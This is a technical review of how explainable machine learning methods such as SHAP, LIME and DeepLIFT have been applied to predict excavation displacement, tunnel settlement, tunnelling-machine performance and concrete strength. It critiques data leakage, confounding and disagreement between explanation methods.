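*Prediction of Excavation-Induced Displacement Using Interpretable and SSA-Enhanced XGBoost Model* (2025) concerns a pit about 11 m deep in Guangzhou. The researchers had 83 daily records of excavation depth, groundwater level, and the vertical and horizontal displacement of the retaining structure. They predicted each displacement from the other three quantities. On 17 test records, XGBoost reached an R² of 0.988 for vertical displacement and 0.990 for horizontal displacement. The RMSE for vertical displacement was 0.785 mm. The paper gives the horizontal RMSE as 5.684 mm in one place and 5.084 mm in another.

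According to SHAP, vertical displacement accounts for 84.1% of the total importance in predicting horizontal displacement, groundwater for 8.8% and excavation depth for 7.1%. Horizontal displacement ranks first in the model that predicts vertical displacement. The researchers suggest that the soil behind the wall sinks when the wall moves outward, and that settlement weakens the soil and causes the wall to move further.

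Both mechanisms may be real, but the SHAP values can't confirm either. The two displacements grow together as the crew digs, so each would predict the other well even if neither affected the other. The low rank of excavation depth is also misleading. Digging deeper causes both movements, but once the model has one of them as an input, depth adds little information about the other. It would be dangerous for a contractor to conclude from the ranking that depth hardly matters.

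The model also needs one displacement to predict the other on the same day. A surveyor who can measure one can usually measure the other, so an early warning would require predicting tomorrow's displacement from today's readings.

The reported accuracy also has problems. The instruments did not produce readings every day, so the researchers filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between measurements. If the wall had moved 10 mm by Monday and 14 mm by Wednesday, Tuesday's record would show 12 mm, and its other columns would be midpoints too. A model that has Monday and Wednesday in its training data can easily predict Tuesday. The researchers also tuned their models by minimising the sum of the training and test errors, so the test data influenced which models were chosen. However, tuning did not change XGBoost's errors for vertical displacement.

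### Wall deflection and neighbouring tunnels

Other researchers use design data, which engineers have before digging begins. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of feature importance to retaining wall deformation of excavation*, trained XGBoost to predict a retaining wall's maximum sideways deflection from the parameters of the excavation's support structure, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They used SHAP to rank the inputs, examine their interactions and split individual predictions into a base value and a contribution from each input.

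Dividing a prediction among inputs the designer can still change, such as wall stiffness, is more useful for design than dividing it among measurements of the wall's own movement. However, an input's SHAP share is not the effect of changing that input. Even comparing the model's predictions for a stiffer and a weaker wall may mislead, because engineers choose stiff walls for deep pits in poor soil.

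Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting existing tunnel deformation from adjacent foundation pit construction*, predicted how much an existing tunnel deforms when a contractor digs a pit beside it. They first reduced the inputs to ten by repeatedly training a random forest and removing the least important inputs. Their final model, NGBoost, is a tree ensemble that predicts a probability distribution instead of a single number. Its R² ranged from 0.914 to 0.935 and its average percentage error from 3.08% to 10.71%. They used SHAP to identify the construction parameters that most influenced the predictions.

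Removing inputs before applying SHAP affects the explanation. If two inputs vary together and the selection step drops one, SHAP credits the remaining one with the effect of both. A shorter list of inputs is easier to read, but an engineer can't assume that the dropped inputs have no effect on the tunnel.

### Settlement above new tunnels

*Investigation of feature contribution to shield tunneling-induced settlement using Shapley additive explanations* (Kannangara, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) was a relatively early use of SHAP to study tunnelling settlement. The researchers combined records from two metro projects in Hangzhou and used 14 inputs to predict the maximum surface settlement. The best of four methods for selecting inputs was Boruta, which keeps an input only if it is more important than randomly shuffled copies of the inputs. The inputs it kept covered the tunnel's geometry, the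 geology and the operation of the tunnelling machine.

SHAP linked both silty clay and low pressure at the top of the tunnel face to larger predicted settlements. The pressure finding makes physical sense because too little pressure lets soil move into the machine. It is also more useful than a ranking because it shows the direction of the effect, which an engineer can check.

Sioutas and Benardos (2024), in *Boosting Model Interpretability for Transparent ML in TBM Tunneling*, studied an extension of the Athens Metro. To predict settlement, they used 61 records from a 585 m stretch, with 16 input variables. The main neural network had an average accuracy of 80.1% on the test data, or an error of about 20%. In the SHAP analysis, the depth of the tunnel relative to the water table and the cohesion of the soil above it had the most influence on the predictions, while the machine's penetration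 speed had little.

The network has more than 1,000 adjustable weights but was trained on about 49 records and tested on about 12. Its mean squared error was nine times as large on the test data as on the training data. Sioutas and Benardos also retrained the network without stoppage time, without grout volume and without the amount of excavated soil. The average accuracy stayed between 79.3% and 80.7%. With so few test records, these differences are almost no evidence of how much each input matters.

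The highest-ranked inputs may also act as a proxy for location. Water level, soil cover and distance from the shaft change slowly along the route, so a particular combination of their values can identify a short stretch of tunnel. If settlement was high there for some unrecorded reason, such as a pocket of loose soil, the network can still learn to predict it, and SHAP will attribute the prediction to the water level.

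In *Predictive Models to Evaluate the Interaction Effect of Soil-Tunnel Interaction Parameters*, Hassan, Shitote and colleagues (2022) used partial dependence plots instead of SHAP. Their data came from Hyde Park in London, where a Crossrail tunnelling machine passed under 239 surface and 104 underground monitoring points. They trained neural networks on 12 inputs, with an RMSE of 0.133 on standardised data. They concluded from the plots that engineers should pay close attention to the soil's moisture content and plasticity.

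Two of their inputs come close to containing the answer. Engineers commonly describe the dip in the ground above a tunnel with a bell-shaped curve:

$$S(y)=S_{\max}\,e^{-y^2/2i^2},\qquad S_{\max}=\frac{V_l\,\pi D^2/4}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,i}$$

$S(y)$ is the settlement at a sideways distance $y$ from the tunnel, $i$ is the width of the dip, $D$ is the tunnel's diameter, and $V_l$ is the volume loss, the dip's volume as a share of the tunnel's volume. Engineers normally find $V_l$ and $i$ by fitting this curve to measured settlements. Hassan and colleagues used both as inputs. For the 7.1 m tunnel, a volume loss of 0.73% and a width of 13.5 m imply a maximum settlement of 8.5 mm, while 0.55% and 17 m imply 5.1 mm. These inputs therefore already contain much of the settlement information that the network is supposed to predict.

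The conclusion about soil is even weaker. Hassan and colleagues took the soil properties from published laboratory studies of London clay, and all the monitoring points were in one park above one tunnel. The data therefore provide little evidence of how settlement differs between wetter and drier clay. In their linear regression for the surface, stronger clay is associated with larger settlement, the opposite of what an engineer would expect.

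### Roof movement in a water tunnel

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning approach for TBM tunnel crown convergence prediction*, used a larger dataset of 1,501 samples from a 283 km water tunnel in Xinjiang. They started with nine inputs and removed three rock properties that were strongly correlated with others. They tested on a randomly chosen 20% of the samples. The best model, LightGBM, had an RMSE of 0.91 mm and an R² of 0.964.

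| Input | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Time since the first support was completed | 0.1366 |
| Rock grade (a higher grade means poorer rock) | 0.0871 |
| Tunnel depth divided by diameter | 0.0528 |
| Height of the steel arches | 0.0200 |
| Compressive strength of wet rock | 0.0093 |
| Rock quality designation (how intact the rock is) | 0.0047 |

As expected, time ranks first, because roof movement accumulates from the day the instruments begin recording it. A more informative result is that time affects the predictions more in poor rock than in good rock. This agrees with what engineers know about creep, the slow deformation of rock under a steady load.

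Strength and intactness may still be important despite their low values. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that rock grade already contains much of the same information. The removed properties (cohesion, friction angle and tensile strength) probably also contribute to rock grade's high rank.

### Speed and position of the machine

Sioutas and Benardos also predicted the speed of the Athens machine, using 1,026 records from 1,624 m of tunnel. On the test data, XGBoost had an RMSE of 1.38 mm per minute and a neural network had 1.50. Speeds in the dataset had a standard deviation of 2.19 mm per minute, so if the test data varied as much, R² was about 0.60 for XGBoost and 0.53 for the neural network. On the training data, R² for XGBoost was about 0.92.

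SHAP ranked the tonnes of soil excavated per hour first in both models. But a machine that advances faster removes more soil. The average speed was 17.17 mm per minute, or 1.03 m per hour, and the machine was 9.49 m in diameter, so it cut about 73 m³ of ground per hour. The average excavation rate was 182 tonnes per hour, which implies a plausible density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre. The top-ranked input is therefore almost the output in different units. (Other importance measures that Sioutas and Benardos tried ranked it near the bottom.)

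The shares of time that the crew spent advancing, building rings and standing still also ranked high. Sioutas and Benardos take this as a sign that the models are consistent with engineering knowledge. However, a slow machine takes longer to advance far enough for the next ring, so it spends a larger share of its time advancing. That share is at least partly a result of the speed, so changing it would not necessarily make the machine faster.

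*Data-driven transformer-based explainable deep learning model for real-time TBM performance prediction* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines an LSTM with a Transformer, a neural network that uses attention to weight different parts of its input. The model predicted penetration rate with an R² of 0.977 and an average percentage error of 1.5%. According to SHAP, the most influential inputs were the previous penetration rate and thrust cylinder groups A and F.

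The first of these is a reason to compare the model with a very simple forecast. If a forecaster just repeats the last reading, and consecutive readings have a correlation of $\rho$, then over a long, steady series

$$R^2=1-2(1-\rho)=2\rho-1$$

With a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive speed readings, repeating the last reading gives an R² of 0.98. A model can therefore score very well without learning much about how thrust affects speed. SHAP helps by showing that the model depends on the previous reading. To find out how much the thrust readings contribute, researchers could compare the model's error with that of a forecast that repeats the last reading, especially when the speed changes suddenly.

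Zhen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable deep learning approach to enhance the prediction of shield tunnel*, predicted how far a machine on the Xiamen Metro strayed from its planned route, both horizontally and vertically. They had 22 inputs from 457 rings of tunnel and trained a separate model for each of four types of ground. The models also use attention, but Zhen, Lai and colleagues consider its weights hard to interpret and used DeepLIFT for the explanations. This method compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference, then divides the difference among the inputs:

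$$\sum_i C_i=f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})$$

$C_i$ is the contribution of input $i$. The researchers scaled every input from 0 to 1 and set the reference to zero, so the reference represents a machine with its lowest recorded thrust, pressure and speed all at once, though these may never have occurred together. Zhen, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference is critical and difficult.

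| Ground | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gravelly clay soil | 1.95 mm | 0.90 |
| Weathered granite with silty clay | 2.47 mm | 0.85 |
| Weathered granite | 2.25 mm | 0.90 |
| Reclaimed marine sand | 1.73 mm | 0.95 |

The thrust of the cylinders had the most influence in all four types of ground, followed by chamber pressure. The distance the cylinders had extended was among the least important inputs. Where either speed or penetration per turn of the cutting wheel ranked high, the other tended to rank low. Their correlation was 0.92 and 0.97 in the two types of ground for which the researchers report it, because penetration is speed divided by the rate of rotation. A model can use either one, so their separate ranks mean little.

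As a check, the researchers trained new models for the marine sand with different inputs. A model using only thrust and chamber pressure had an average error of 2.53 mm. Adding the cylinder extensions raised the error to 2.70 mm, which seems to confirm their low rank, but the model with all 22 inputs, including the extensions, had the lowest error, at 1.73 mm. The test shows how useful certain inputs are to newly trained models, but it is weaker evidence of how the original model uses them.

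### What a random split tests

The table summarises the studies based on a single project.

| Study | Data | Predicted quantity | Test error | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 46 points over 122 days | Settlement at a building | 0.131, presumably mm | Ground settlement around the pit |
| *Prediction of Excavation-Induced Displacement Using Interpretable and SSA-Enhanced XGBoost Model* | 83 daily records | Horizontal displacement | RMSE 5.1 or 5.7 mm | Vertical displacement |
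| Sioutas and Benardos | 61 records | Surface settlement | About 20% | Water table, soil cohesion |
| Sioutas and Benardos | 1,026 records | Machine speed | RMSE 1.38 mm/min | Excavated soil per hour, shares of time |
| Hassan and colleagues | 239 surface points | Surface settlement | RMSE 0.133, standardised | No ranking; emphasis on moisture and plasticity |
| Hu, Wu and colleagues | 1,501 samples | Roof movement | RMSE 0.91 mm | Time, rock grade |
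| Zhen, Lai and colleagues | 457 rings | Machine position | 1.7 to 2.5 mm | Thrust, chamber pressure |

Readings taken close together in time or space resemble each other, so splitting them randomly into training and test data causes the same problem as having one concrete recipe in both. If the roof at one point in a tunnel has moved 8.0 mm by day 20 and 8.2 mm by day 22, a model trained on those readings can predict day 21 almost perfectly by interpolation. The problem is harder to avoid than with concrete because the readings may not fall into clearly separate groups.

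Hu, Wu and colleagues say they split their samples at random. The other researchers in the table give the proportions of their splits but not how they chose the test data. In the Guangzhou study, the test days were probably scattered among the training days, because an R² of 0.99 would be very surprising if they were the last 17 days. The wall's displacement generally grows as the pit deepens, and tree ensembles are poor at predicting values beyond the range of their training data.

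Inputs can also act as labels, as the exact amount of stone can for a concrete mix. In the Xinjiang data, rock strength has only four distinct values and arch height only three, so together with depth and rock grade they can identify a particular section of the tunnel. The model could learn a separate curve of movement over time for each section, and SHAP would then assign importance to rock grade even if it had no effect on how the roof moved.

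Hu, Wu and colleagues also tested the model on six named sections and obtained an average RMSE of 0.91 mm, almost the same as before. All six sections lie within 160 m of each other in the same tunnel, and the researchers do not say that they excluded them from the training data. The test is therefore weak evidence that the model would be as accurate in other rock.

A fairer test for a forecast is to train the model on the earlier part of a project and test it on the later part, with a gap between the training and test readings. To test a claim about a certain type of rock, researchers should hold out whole sections of tunnel. To find out whether a model will work for the next contractor, they have to hold out a whole project.

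### When the crew reacts to the ground

Even with a perfect split, a tunnelling machine's settings can be associated with bad conditions without causing them, because the crew changes the settings in response to the ground. For example, the driver might use more pressure in soft ground than in firm ground to prevent a collapse, so high pressure would be associated with soft ground without causing it.

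| Ground | Chamber pressure | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1.0 bar | 6 mm |
| Firm | 1.4 bar | 4 mm |
| Soft | 1.8 bar | 14 mm |
| Soft | 2.2 bar | 12 mm |

In either type of ground, each additional bar of pressure reduces settlement by 5 mm. But in a linear regression with pressure as its only input, predicted settlement rises by 7 mm per bar. At 2.2 bar, which is 0.6 bar above the average, SHAP therefore attributes +4.2 mm of settlement to the pressure. This explains the regression faithfully, but a driver who followed it would lower the pressure in soft ground and increase the settlement.

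If the model also has ground type as an input, it can find the correct effect in this example. Real site records rarely describe the ground so completely. Boreholes are some distance apart, and an experienced driver may react to vibration or the look of the excavated soil, neither of which is in the data.

Sioutas and Benardos left geology out of their models of speed to test whether operating data could compensate for it. This is a reasonable test, but it means that any information the models have about the ground comes from the machine readings. For example, high torque may indicate hard ground, in which case SHAP attributes the ground's effect to torque.

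Zhen, Lai and colleagues reduced this problem by training a separate model for each type of ground. Another problem remains, because the driver also reacts to the machine's position. They explain that a driver can turn the machine left by increasing the thrust of cylinder group A and reducing that of group C. If the machine drifts to the right and the driver corrects it, the data will contain high thrust in group A while the machine is still too far right. A model may then associate that thrust with a deviation to the right, although it pushes the machine left. The published rankings use absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the association.

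In Hassan and colleagues' linear regressions for Hyde Park, higher face pressure is associated with less settlement at the surface (a coefficient of −0.48) but more underground (+0.51). Neither coefficient is a sound basis for choosing a pressure. The ground may respond differently at different depths, and the pressure may also have changed as the machine moved closer, in which case the regressions cannot fully separate the effect of pressure from that of distance.

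Pan and colleagues attribute the fall in risk after day 36 to protective measures on the site, but their model has no input for these measures. It could learn that risk falls at that stage of a dig and predict too low a risk for a pit where nobody took the same precautions. Similarly, tunnel engineers tend to install stronger steel arches in poor rock, so data from finished tunnels may understate how much the arches help.

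Some researchers address this with explicit causal models. A contractor could also collect better data by varying a setting on purpose. The crew could alternate between two chamber pressures that the engineers consider safe, switching every few rings on a schedule fixed in advance, while surveyors measure the settlement above. The driver's judgement would then no longer determine which ground gets which pressure, except where safety required an override. The crew would have to record every override.

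### Does an explanation carry over to another site?

None of the studies in the table tested its model on a second project. Pan and colleagues tested theirs on one building, though they write that it can "seamlessly transition" to others. Hu, Wu and colleagues list their reliance on a single tunnel as a limitation, and Zhen, Lai and colleagues warn that the size of their model may make it less reliable on other projects. Kannangara and colleagues had data from two projects but report findings only for the combined dataset, so their results don't show whether a model trained on one project would work on the other.

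The models for four types of ground in Xiamen come closest to allowing a comparison of explanations. Thrust was important and cylinder extension unimportant in all four, but other findings varied. Pressure in the lower part of the chamber generally mattered more than pressure elsewhere, but in marine sand the upper left sensor ranked highest among the pressure readings. Zhen, Lai and colleagues suggest that large surface settlement in the loose sand affected the upper chamber. All four models used data from the same machine and project, and the researchers did not test a model from one type of ground on another, so it is unclear how much of the agreement reflects the way that crew drove the machine.

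The ranking of inputs can differ between two sites even if the explanation is sound, because it also depends on how widely each input varies. If pressure varies ten times as much at one site, it may rank first there and last at the other, even though each extra bar reduces settlement equally at both. Comparing the size and direction of the effect over the range of pressures used at both sites would be better than comparing rankings.

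The two Hangzhou projects would suit such a test. Researchers could train a model on the first, record how much its predicted settlement increases when the face pressure drops by a set amount, and then measure its errors on the second. A separate model trained on the second project would show whether low pressure has a similar effect there. Even if it does, the crews may have followed the same rules for setting the pressure, so a comparison between contractors who work differently would be more convincing.

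## When two methods or two models give different explanations

Even with the same data, two models of similar accuracy may rank the inputs differently, and so may two explanation methods applied to the same model.

### Three models of basalt-fibre concrete

Kulasooriya and colleagues made both comparisons on concrete that contains short fibres of basalt, a volcanic rock. They used three public datasets, one each for 28-day compressive strength, flexural strength (resistance to bending) and tensile strength (resistance to being pulled apart). The ten inputs were cement, fly ash, silica ash, water, sand, stone, superplasticizer, and the content, length and diameter of the fibres.

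For each dataset, they trained a single decision tree, a gradient boosting model and LightGBM, a faster form of gradient boosting. They tried several ways of dividing the data and kept 70% for training and 30% for testing because that split gave the highest accuracy, so the test scores are probably a little too high.

| Test R² | Decision tree | Gradient boosting | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressive strength | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.918 |
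| Flexural strength | 0.802 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Tensile strength | 0.935 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

The scores for compressive strength are close, but the SHAP rankings differ. The table leaves out ranks six to nine. Water's fourth place for the decision tree is inferred by elimination from the written description.

| Rank for compressive strength | Decision tree | Gradient boosting | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
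| 1 | Silica ash | Cement | Cement |
| 2 | Sand | Sand | Sand |
| 3 | Cement | Silica ash | Water |
| 4 | Water | Water | Silica ash |
| 5 | Superplasticizer | Superplasticizer | Superplasticizer |
| 10 | Fibre diameter | Fibre diameter | Fibre diameter |

The models also differ in the direction of some effects. More water lowers the predicted strength in both boosting models, as Abrams' law implies, but its effect has no clear direction in the decision tree. Fly ash noticeably raises the prediction in the decision tree and LightGBM but not in gradient boosting.

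For flexural strength, the decision tree and gradient boosting rank silica ash first and cement second, while LightGBM reverses them. For tensile strength, the decision tree ranks silica ash last, while both boosting models rank fly ash last. Some of the reported differences may come from misreading the plots. Kulasooriya and colleagues write that more cement lowers the decision tree's prediction of flexural strength, but also that the tree's six highest-ranked inputs, including cement, all have a positive effect.

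The explanations differ most for one specimen with high tensile strength. SHAP attributes 4.29 MPa of its predicted strength to fibre diameter in the decision tree and 3.57 MPa in gradient boosting, but ranks fibre diameter as the least important input in LightGBM. The first two contributions are very large, since the standard deviation of tensile strength in this dataset is only about 1.7 MPa, as estimated from the test scores. If the three models predict a similar strength for this specimen, LightGBM must reach it mostly through other inputs. For a specimen with high compressive strength, by contrast, SHAP ranks the same four inputs highest, in the same order, for all three models.

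Kulasooriya and colleagues conclude that with limited data, explanations tend to depend more on the algorithm than on the data. This is plausible because a small dataset rarely contains enough varied mixes to rule out alternative explanations. But they didn't vary the amount of data or retrain the same algorithm on different samples. A second decision tree trained on another random 70% of the mixes might have differed from the first as much as LightGBM did. Repeating the training on a quarter, half and all of the data would show whether the rankings converge.

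They also recommend surveys or trials in which domain experts assess the explanations' fidelity. However, reading an explanation lets experts judge only whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

### SHAP and LIME on the same specimen

Kulasooriya and colleagues then applied LIME to the same specimens. For compressive strength, LIME and SHAP both rank silica ash first in all three models. For tensile strength, both rank fibre diameter first in the gradient boosting model, but in the decision tree SHAP ranks fibre diameter first and LIME ranks sand first. The model and the specimen are the same, so the difference must come from the explanation method.

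Part of that difference may come from LIME's random sampling. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the inputs more than dividing a continuous input into ranges did. Kulasooriya and colleagues show one LIME explanation for each model and specimen. Several runs would have shown whether LIME consistently ranks sand above fibre diameter.

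Their version of LIME also divides the inputs into ranges, such as more than 450 kg of cement or between 175 and 185 kg of water, so each coefficient describes the effect of being inside a range rather than the effect of adding a kilogram.

### Five methods on freeze-thaw records

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to five methods in *A comparative analysis of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) models*. They used 347 test records to predict the elastic dynamic modulus of concrete after repeated freezing and thawing. Laboratories obtain this measure of stiffness from vibrations, and it falls as cracks form inside the concrete.

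Two of the five methods, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and GAMI-Net, are models that people can read directly. GAMI-Net has a similar structure to the EBM but builds its curves from small neural networks. The researchers also trained XGBoost and explained it with SHAP, LIME and Shapash, a software package that presents feature attributions in a more readable form.

The researchers identified the number of freeze-thaw cycles and the water content as the most critical inputs, and found that the interaction between the two had the greatest influence on the damage. This makes physical sense because water expands when it freezes, and each cycle can widen the cracks. They preferred GAMI-Net because it predicted best, with an R² of 0.95 and an RMSE of 0.04, and because its interpretations were the most stable and physically consistent. For showing interactions, they found the two-dimensional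 heat maps from GAMI-Net and the EBM more intuitive than SHAP plots.

These are reasonable grounds for choosing a model, but they don't show which explanation method is the most faithful. GAMI-Net's curves and the SHAP values for XGBoost describe different models, so both may be correct even if they conflict. Applying SHAP and LIME to GAMI-Net as well would have kept the model constant and allowed their explanations to be checked against GAMI-Net's own curves. Shapash is not fully independent of SHAP, because it normally displays contributions that SHAP has calculated.

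### Two models that the data cannot tell apart

Collinearity, meaning that inputs vary together, is a common reason why two accurate models have different explanations. Suppose that two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each standardised to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and are equal in every row of the data. One model computes $2x_1$ and another computes $x_1+x_2$. Their predictions are identical on all the data, and no test set in which the two inputs are also equal can show which model is better.

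For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and average inputs $\mu_i$, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the interventional SHAP value, which fills in missing inputs from other cases, as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

At $x_1=x_2=1$, this gives the following shares. The last row adds a third model that fits the data equally well.

| Model | Prediction | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
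|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $-3x_1+5x_2$ | 2 | −3 | 5 |

Each explanation is faithful to its own model, yet even the sign of the first share is uncertain.

Engineers also adjust mix ingredients together. A laboratory that reduces the water in a mix usually adds superplasticizer to compensate. Let $x_1$ be the reduction in water and $x_2$ the dose of superplasticizer. In the first model, all the extra strength comes from the reduction in water. In the second, half comes from each change, and in the third, removing water weakens the concrete. To distinguish between the models, the laboratory would have to cast a mix with less water and an average dose of superplasticizer ($x_1=1$, $x_2=0$), for which they predict 2, 1 and −3 respectively.

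The amounts of different ingredients in real concrete mixes are rarely perfectly correlated, so the data usually contain some evidence about their separate effects. When that evidence is weak, the training procedure strongly influences how much importance each ingredient receives. For example, a decision tree that has already split the mixes by water gains little from splitting them again by superplasticizer, so whichever input it uses first tends to receive most of the importance.

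Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, estimate the size of this effect. In their idealised account of gradient boosting, two equally useful inputs with correlation $\rho$ receive importance scores in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{favoured input}}{\text{other input}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

and the random seed determines which input is favoured. For a correlation as strong as the one between cement and the water-cement ratio in Peng and Zhu's data (−0.88), the ratio is about 4.4. Random forests even out the scores as they add trees, whereas a lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, may ignore one of the inputs completely.

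Caraker and colleagues also proved that, when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to the models, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning it places every input above or below every other. If one good model relies more on water and an equally good one relies more on superplasticizer, a single ranking faithful to both would have to put water both above and below superplasticizer. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining. A ranking can still be right about one model, but retraining that model may change the ranking even if the concrete stays the same.

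### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. Two compare the highest-ranked inputs, by counting how many appear in both lists and how many have the same rank in both. Two more also require the direction of the effect to match. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of inputs, either by the share of pairs in the same order or by Spearman's rank correlation:

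$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between an input's two ranks and $n$ is the number of inputs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The measures can give different impressions of the same rankings. The table shows four of them applied to the SHAP rankings for the compressive strength of basalt-fibre concrete.

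| Measure | Decision tree and gradient boosting | Decision tree and LightGBM | Gradient boosting and LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three inputs in common | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Top three inputs with the same rank | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Pairs in the same order, top five | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank correlation, top five | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The decision tree and gradient boosting have the same top three if order is ignored. By the other measures, the two boosting models agree most closely.

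SHAP and LIME also agree only partly in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk. Eight inputs are in both methods' top ten, but the two methods order only 20 of the 28 possible pairs of those eight the same way. The input LIME ranks first is eleventh in the SHAP ranking.

None of these measures reflects the size of an effect. If two inputs have average absolute SHAP values of 5.0 and 4.9 MPa, a tiny change can reverse their order. Kulasooriya and colleagues call the importance of water and silica ash comparable in the two boosting models, even though the order differs. Nearly all of Krishna's interviewees said the values from different methods are not directly comparable. But SHAP values for two models of concrete strength are both in MPa, so researchers can report the differences in MPa as well as in ranks.

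Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to a neural network that predicts a criminal risk score from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, which suggests that it may grow with the number of inputs.

Explanations also often differ between models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each of 24 classification datasets and compared their SHAP rankings on cases that all five put in the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the regression.

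Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to the type of model, but the study used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the regression. This weakens the evidence, because the version can affect the explanation. *Comparing explanations of molecular machine learning models generated with different methods* reports that two ways of calculating Shapley values gave different distributions of importance for the same predictions. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

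In another of Thackshanaramana's experiments, XGBoost models with different random seeds had identical rankings. This may not contradict the instability that Caraker and colleagues found, because XGBoost's default settings use all the rows and columns for every tree, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. To measure stability, researchers have to vary something that affects the model, such as the sample of mixes.

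### Combining rankings

When explanation methods disagree, researchers may combine their rankings. *Comparative Analysis of Model-Agnostic Explanation Methods in Materials Science* (Przybyłowska, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on models that predict the properties of molecules from their chemical substructures. The methods' rankings of the substructures differed considerably. The researchers combined the rankings by mean rank and by robust rank aggregation, which scores an input by how unlikely its high positions would be if every list were in random order. Robust rank aggregation limits the influence of a single unusual list. The researchers describe the combined rankings, especially those from robust rank aggregation, as a "well-balanced compromise".

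A compromise ranking may be no closer to the truth than the best of the original rankings. In the same study, SHAP was highly effective, while counterfactual methods designed for chemistry often failed to identify important features. If a method fails such a test, it makes more sense to leave it out than to average it with better ones. Robust rank aggregation also can't remove an error that most of the rankings share.

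The mean rank depends on which models it includes. For the compressive strength of basalt-fibre concrete, the mean ranks over the three models are 1.67 for cement, 2 for sand and 2.67 for silica ash, but two of the three models use boosting. If the researchers had instead trained one gradient boosting model and two decision trees that ranked the inputs identically, silica ash would have come first with 1.67 and cement third with 2.33.

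*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* argues that averaging SHAP and LIME rankings that disagree on order produces a meaningless consensus. The criticism is fair because the combined ranking is not the explanation of any model. However, if several models' SHAP values for the same mix are calculated with the same background data, their averages are exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages the predictions. In the two-model example, averaging the shares (2, 0) and (1, 1) gives (1.5, 0.5), which is the correct explanation of $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$. An engineer who uses the averaged prediction can therefore explain it with the averaged SHAP values.

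Averaging over many retrained models can also reveal which inputs cannot be separated using the data. Caraker and colleagues found that with at least 25 models, the order of two inputs changed less than 1% of the time, but interchangeable inputs came out tied. A tie between water and superplasticizer is less misleading than an order that depends on the random seed, but it doesn't show how much strength either one adds.

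Data scientists have no settled way of dealing with disagreement between explanations. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 who had encountered it how they handled it. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five described no way of resolving it, and two suggested measuring something like faithfulness.

### When the explanations agree

Agreement between methods is some evidence that they describe the model correctly, particularly if they compute their explanations in different ways. *XALIGN* (2026), which displays explanations from two versions of SHAP and from LIME side by side, treats agreement across methods as the most informative kind of agreement. But faithful explanations of the same model will all reflect its mistakes, and models trained on the same data can share the errors in that data.

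In all three models in the basalt-fibre study, more superplasticizer lowers the predicted tensile strength, although it raises the predicted compressive strength. Concrete that is stronger in compression is usually stronger in tension too, so the tensile result is suspect even though the models agree. The mixes with the most superplasticizer in the tensile dataset may have differed in some other way that weakened them.

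In all three models, strength is also highest at a fibre content of 0.1 to 0.2. Kulasooriya and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which compressive and tensile strength peaked at 1% fibre by volume. If their own dataset also gives fibre content as a percentage of volume, the models' optimum is far below the experimental one. Differences between the mixes may explain the gap, but training another model on the same data would not show whether they do.

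### Different questions, different answers

Sometimes two methods give different explanations and both are correct. In an invented example, a model predicts the strength of a mix that is 180 days old. SHAP attributes +9 MPa to age because the mix is much older than average. LIME, set up to report a slope, gives age a coefficient near zero because another day adds hardly any strength after six months. An engineer needs the SHAP value to understand why the prediction is high, and the LIME slope to decide whether to wait another week.

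The choice between the two kinds of SHAP calculation is similar. A conditional calculation uses the known inputs to infer the missing ones. In the two-model example, each input determines the other, so both models receive the shares (1, 1). The explanations then agree, but $x_2$ gets half the credit in a model that doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues call the interventional calculation "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data".

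They tested the interventional and conditional rankings on two tasks with different aims. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking, because it credits only the inputs that the model uses. In the second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso regression to predict it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the regression had ignored some of them in favour of correlated genes.

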